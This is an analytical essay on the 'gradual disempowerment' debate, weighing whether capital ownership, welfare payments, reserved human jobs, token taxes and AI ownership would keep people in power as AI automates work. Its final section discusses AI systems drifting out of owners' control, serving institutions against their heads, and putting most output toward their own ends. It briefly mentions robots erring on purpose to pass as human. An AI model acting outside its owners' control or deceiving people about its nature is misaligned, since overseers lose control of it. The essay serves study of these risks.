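Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that human owners of capital would keep their economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition should push their pay down toward the cost of the computing they run on, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies. An AI that spends all its wages on computing can't save, so it can't buy up the economy. If AI systems earned much more than that, governments could tax over half of their income and give the money to people.

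The owners' spending would also steer production. If people have nearly all the spare money, companies have a reason to make houses, medicines and films for them, and to build data centers only to the extent that they help make things people want.

One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, monkeys would have no need to worry about humans as long as humans bred until they could barely feed themselves. A trillion AI workers with no savings would still use a lot of land and electricity. Davidson replied that the human economy makes nothing for monkeys, while AI workers would serve human customers. This is a good answer if people direct the spending. But the commenter pointed out that AI-run organizations could make consumption hard to tell apart from investment. A company might build computers that serve no customer and record them as a business expense, which a tax office would find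 hard to challenge.

Money may also be a poor guide to who shapes culture. Kulveit replied to Davidson that economists usually take people's preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. He pointed out that people in India and Pakistan with very little money run some of the anonymous accounts popular on the American right, and influence people more than ten million times richer. If AI produced most of what people read and watched, people could have all the money and still spend it on things AI content had led them to want. Davidson answers that people would own the AI that did this, but human ownership has not prevented clickbait.

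Even if Davidson is right, most people may not benefit. If the economy grew 20-fold and share prices kept pace, someone with $20,000 in shares would have $400,000, while someone with no savings would still have nothing. Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, and objects only that some people would still hold it.

### Aristocrats and kings

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital would not keep people in power. Europe's landed aristocrats had wealth and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still lost their dominant position. Millidge does accept that humanity could become a rentier class, living well off an AI economy to which it contributes almost nothing, and he thinks this may be close to the best outcome for people.

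Landowners could lose economic power without losing any land. Suppose they hold half of an economy worth 100. Over a century, their land doubles in value from 50 to 100, while factories and railways, mostly owned by others, bring the economy's total to 2,000. The landowners are twice as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 5%.

People today can buy shares in many companies at once, which aristocrats could not easily do. Kulveit, citing Millidge, replies that it is hard to own a share of everything while technology is transforming the economy. In the same discussion, another defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private. But such rules exclude AI systems at least as much as they exclude people, so they would mainly help those allowed to invest.

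The aristocrats also lost their position to other people, the manufacturers who owned the factories. The Industrial Revolution is therefore good evidence that one group of owners can lose its position to another, but it doesn't show that humans could lose their position to machines they own. For that to happen, AI systems would have to own the new wealth themselves or control it in practice.

Matthew Barnett draws a different lesson from the decline of the aristocrats, which few people now regret. He suggests that a peaceful decline in human power might also be good, judged impartially. His argument concerns whether disempowerment would be bad, and gives no reason to think ownership would prevent it.

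Kulveit's other example is closer to losing control of something while still owning it in name. English officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in the rates and could spend the money, but today His Majesty's Revenue and Customs answers to the king only in name. People could likewise remain the official owners of companies and heads of governments but have little say in what those institutions do.

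But British kings lost their power partly through force. As another commenter pointed out, Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to monarchs who resisted. The example shows that a title does not guarantee power, but it is weaker evidence of a gradual, unforced loss than Kulveit suggests.

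### Living on payments from the state

People without shares would need the government to give them part of AI's output. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would leave them with less power over the government. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would already have less reason to listen to its citizens. If it also paid their incomes, it could pressure them by threatening to withhold the money.

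People who live on their investments also depend on the state, because it enforces their property rights. Davidson asked why this dependence would matter more than it does today, and one answer was that work limits how much a person can lose. Someone who loses her savings can recover if she still earns $50,000 a year, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to live on. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

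Pensioners are a more encouraging example. They mostly don't work, yet politicians compete for their votes and are often afraid to cut their pensions. But the government still needs younger people's work and taxes, and many of those workers support pensions because they expect to receive one later. If everybody lived like a pensioner, there would be no such workers.

People could also keep their votes while those votes lose much of their effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. That alone need not disempower voters, since politicians already rely on officials for much of this. The greater danger is that a government could ignore an election or restrict protest with few consequences for itself. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees strongly with the paper, doubts that taxation does much to make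 governments listen. He thinks they listen because of what people could do in response, including rebelling and refusing to work.

Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then no longer depend on each year's budget. A government could still seize the accounts, but taking property from millions of people would probably provoke more resistance than letting a benefit fall behind inflation. The plan would have to start while voters still had enough influence to get it passed.

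### When automation can pay for itself

An economy also needs people's savings. When a nurse pays into a pension fund, some of her money may help build a data center. Automation that destroys wages can therefore reduce the savings that fund it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when this stops limiting automation.

They define breakaway as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can cover the whole cost of continued automation. In simplified notation, the test is whether

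B = s₁K + s₂A − T

is at least zero. K is the income earned by physical capital, A is the income earned by AI workers, s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of each that their owners save, and T is the cost of keeping the automated system in repair and extending it to more tasks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that total income is 100. Workers earn 40 and save a tenth of it, or 4. The owners of machines and AI earn 60 and save 30%, or 18. If continued automation costs 20, the remaining 2 must come from workers' savings. Now suppose further automation disrupts the economy and total income falls to 95, of which workers earn 25 and owners 70. The owners now save 21, which covers the cost, so the economy has reached breakaway even though it has shrunk. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen whenever the shift of income toward AI is large enough.

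Reliance on worker finance is the fraction of workers' savings that goes into automation. In the example, this fraction had to be at least one half, but after breakaway it could be zero. Even then, an investor might want workers' money if it was worth more than the cost of raising it.

In the model, raising money from workers costs extra, perhaps because of fees and contracts, and so does switching quickly to other sources. Investors should start relying less on workers' savings when the future costs of using them exceed the future benefits, with later years counting for less. If investors expect wages to fall, they should start while those savings are still useful. For example, a company might gain $10 million this year by raising money from pension funds but expect to lose money by doing so in five years, so it starts looking for other investors now.

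People could therefore lose this kind of leverage while they are still useful. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect employers and workers to invest less in training for tasks they think AI will take over. In both cases, the belief that the capability premise will come true weakens people's position before the premise is actually true.

Breakaway can occur while people still do some essential tasks, and an economy that no longer needs human work might still need workers' savings. Breakaway is also weak evidence of who is in control. If the nurse owns shares in an AI company, her dividends count as income from AI. If everybody held such shares, the economy could pass breakaway with people still choosing every investment. The model also has no bottleneck tasks, because AI workers could keep production going without any human labor. It describes another way institutions need people and another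 way that need could end, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

### Jobs that only people may do

A society could also reserve some jobs for people even though machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, human labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even after full automation becomes possible.

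Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that limits automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the government does nothing for the first 14 years, then slows automation just as wages would otherwise have collapsed, and wages keep growing exponentially. With the values in their simulations, wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the country gives up almost 100% of what it could have produced.

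Reserving jobs for people raises wages and reduces output because the reserved tasks are bottlenecks. If only people were allowed to lay bricks, bricklayers would become rich and all construction would slow down. Reserving the priesthood would barely reduce output, but it would also give priests very little economic leverage.

Some jobs carry power unrelated to their effect on output. Judges can rule against a government, lawmakers can refuse to pass its bills, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. A country might reserve a few million such jobs for humans and automate everything else. Most people would still need another source of income, but a ruler would need the cooperation of many people to use force.

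Korinek and Suh give two reasons why reserved jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending anyone before a human. And robots might become so lifelike that nobody could tell whether a priest was human, especially if the robot made a few mistakes on purpose. Mowshowitz raises the problem that some people would agree to act as fronts for an AI. A law that requires a human judge can't easily stop her from asking an AI what to decide.

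Competition between countries would make it hardest to reserve jobs for humans where doing so most reduced output or military strength. If two countries began with equal economies, and one limited automation and grew by 5% a year while the other grew by 15%, the second economy would be about six times as large after 20 years. The first country would then find it hard to keep up militarily unless the two had agreed on limits. Keeping human judges would reduce output far less, so a country could probably do it without an agreement. Human soldiers would be harder to keep, because an army that waits for people to decide might lose to one that does not. Soldiers' jobs may therefore be among the first that foreign competition threatens, even though reserving them for humans best protects citizens from their own government.

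### Taxing AI where people use it

A tax on AI could fund payments to people without requiring them to work. AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that may be only part of a word. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed.

This would be harder to escape than a tax on profits. A company can move its headquarters or its data centers to a country with lower taxes, but if the user is in Greece, Greece collects the money. Countries with no AI companies of their own would also get revenue.

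To tax tokens, governments would have to know how many each company had sold, and companies would have a reason to underreport. Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers to keep independent counts. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway has done with oil companies. The researchers acknowledge that neither method works reliably yet, so for now auditors would need access to the inside of the models. Companies that ran freely available models on their own computers could avoid the tax altogether unless governments tracked advanced chips.

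Powerful countries could also block it. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs because most of the companies affected were American. Irwin and colleagues answer that a group of countries could act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws. A group with many customers would have a good chance of succeeding, because AI companies would lose a lot by leaving its market. But the United States and China, where most leading AI companies are based, would still decide how to tax those companies' profits.

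The proposal exempts AI that businesses use to make other products, so a factory that replaced 1,000 workers with AI would pay nothing on that AI. Irwin and colleagues designed the proposal for an economy in which labor's share has fallen but people are still the main consumers. They set aside a later stage, in which AI consumes resources for itself, because only the most extreme forecasts include it. People as a whole would be in most danger of losing control of the economy at that stage.

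They want governments to pass such taxes while governments still have an incentive to look after citizens. Early action would help if the law were hard to repeal, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could keep collecting the tax and stop sharing the money.

### Owning an AI without controlling it

Davidson thinks the people at the top would be the last to lose power. He argues that truthful AI advisers would help people avoid disempowerment. This argument is strongest for those at the top, because only a few dozen people might control the leading governments and AI companies. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

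Leaders with good advice might still fail to agree. Each side would want to check that the other's AI would keep its promises. That might require inspecting how the AI was trained, which neither side would let a rival do. They might also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation. One of the paper's coauthors suggested that some leaders would knowingly let AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then. Others might then have to make the same bargain to keep up.

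These are plausible ways for cooperation to break down, but a leader whose AI is loyal could still use it to protect her own position. Mowshowitz suggests that the paper needs a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act on their own, outside their owners' practical control, because owners who insist on supervising them will lose to owners who don't. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who he thinks wrongly assumes that people will control every AI because they own it.

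Davidson answers part of this well. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it and still keep the profits. Competition rewards her for not interfering, but not for giving the AI her property. She loses control only if the AI stops serving her, and Davidson can imagine that happening without any AI seeking power. In his most pessimistic version, people have to use very capable AI to compete, and it puts more than 99% of what it produces toward its own ends.

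Whether this counts as misalignment depends partly on how the word is defined. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He expects an AI that works for a government department or a company to serve the institution, even against the people who nominally run it. If alignment means doing what humanity would want on reflection, almost any disempowerment involves misaligned AI, and Davidson is right by definition. The factual disagreement is whether the people in charge would notice that an institution's AI had stopped serving them, and whether they could still change its instructions.

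AI that can replace nearly all human labor is therefore not enough to cause disempowerment. Most people would lose their influence only if those who own or command the AI could also disregard everyone else's votes and property. This is much easier if AI can do every job, because it can then do the work of soldiers and police. For everyone to lose influence, the owners and rulers must also lose control of the AI, which does not follow from its ability to replace all human workers alone.
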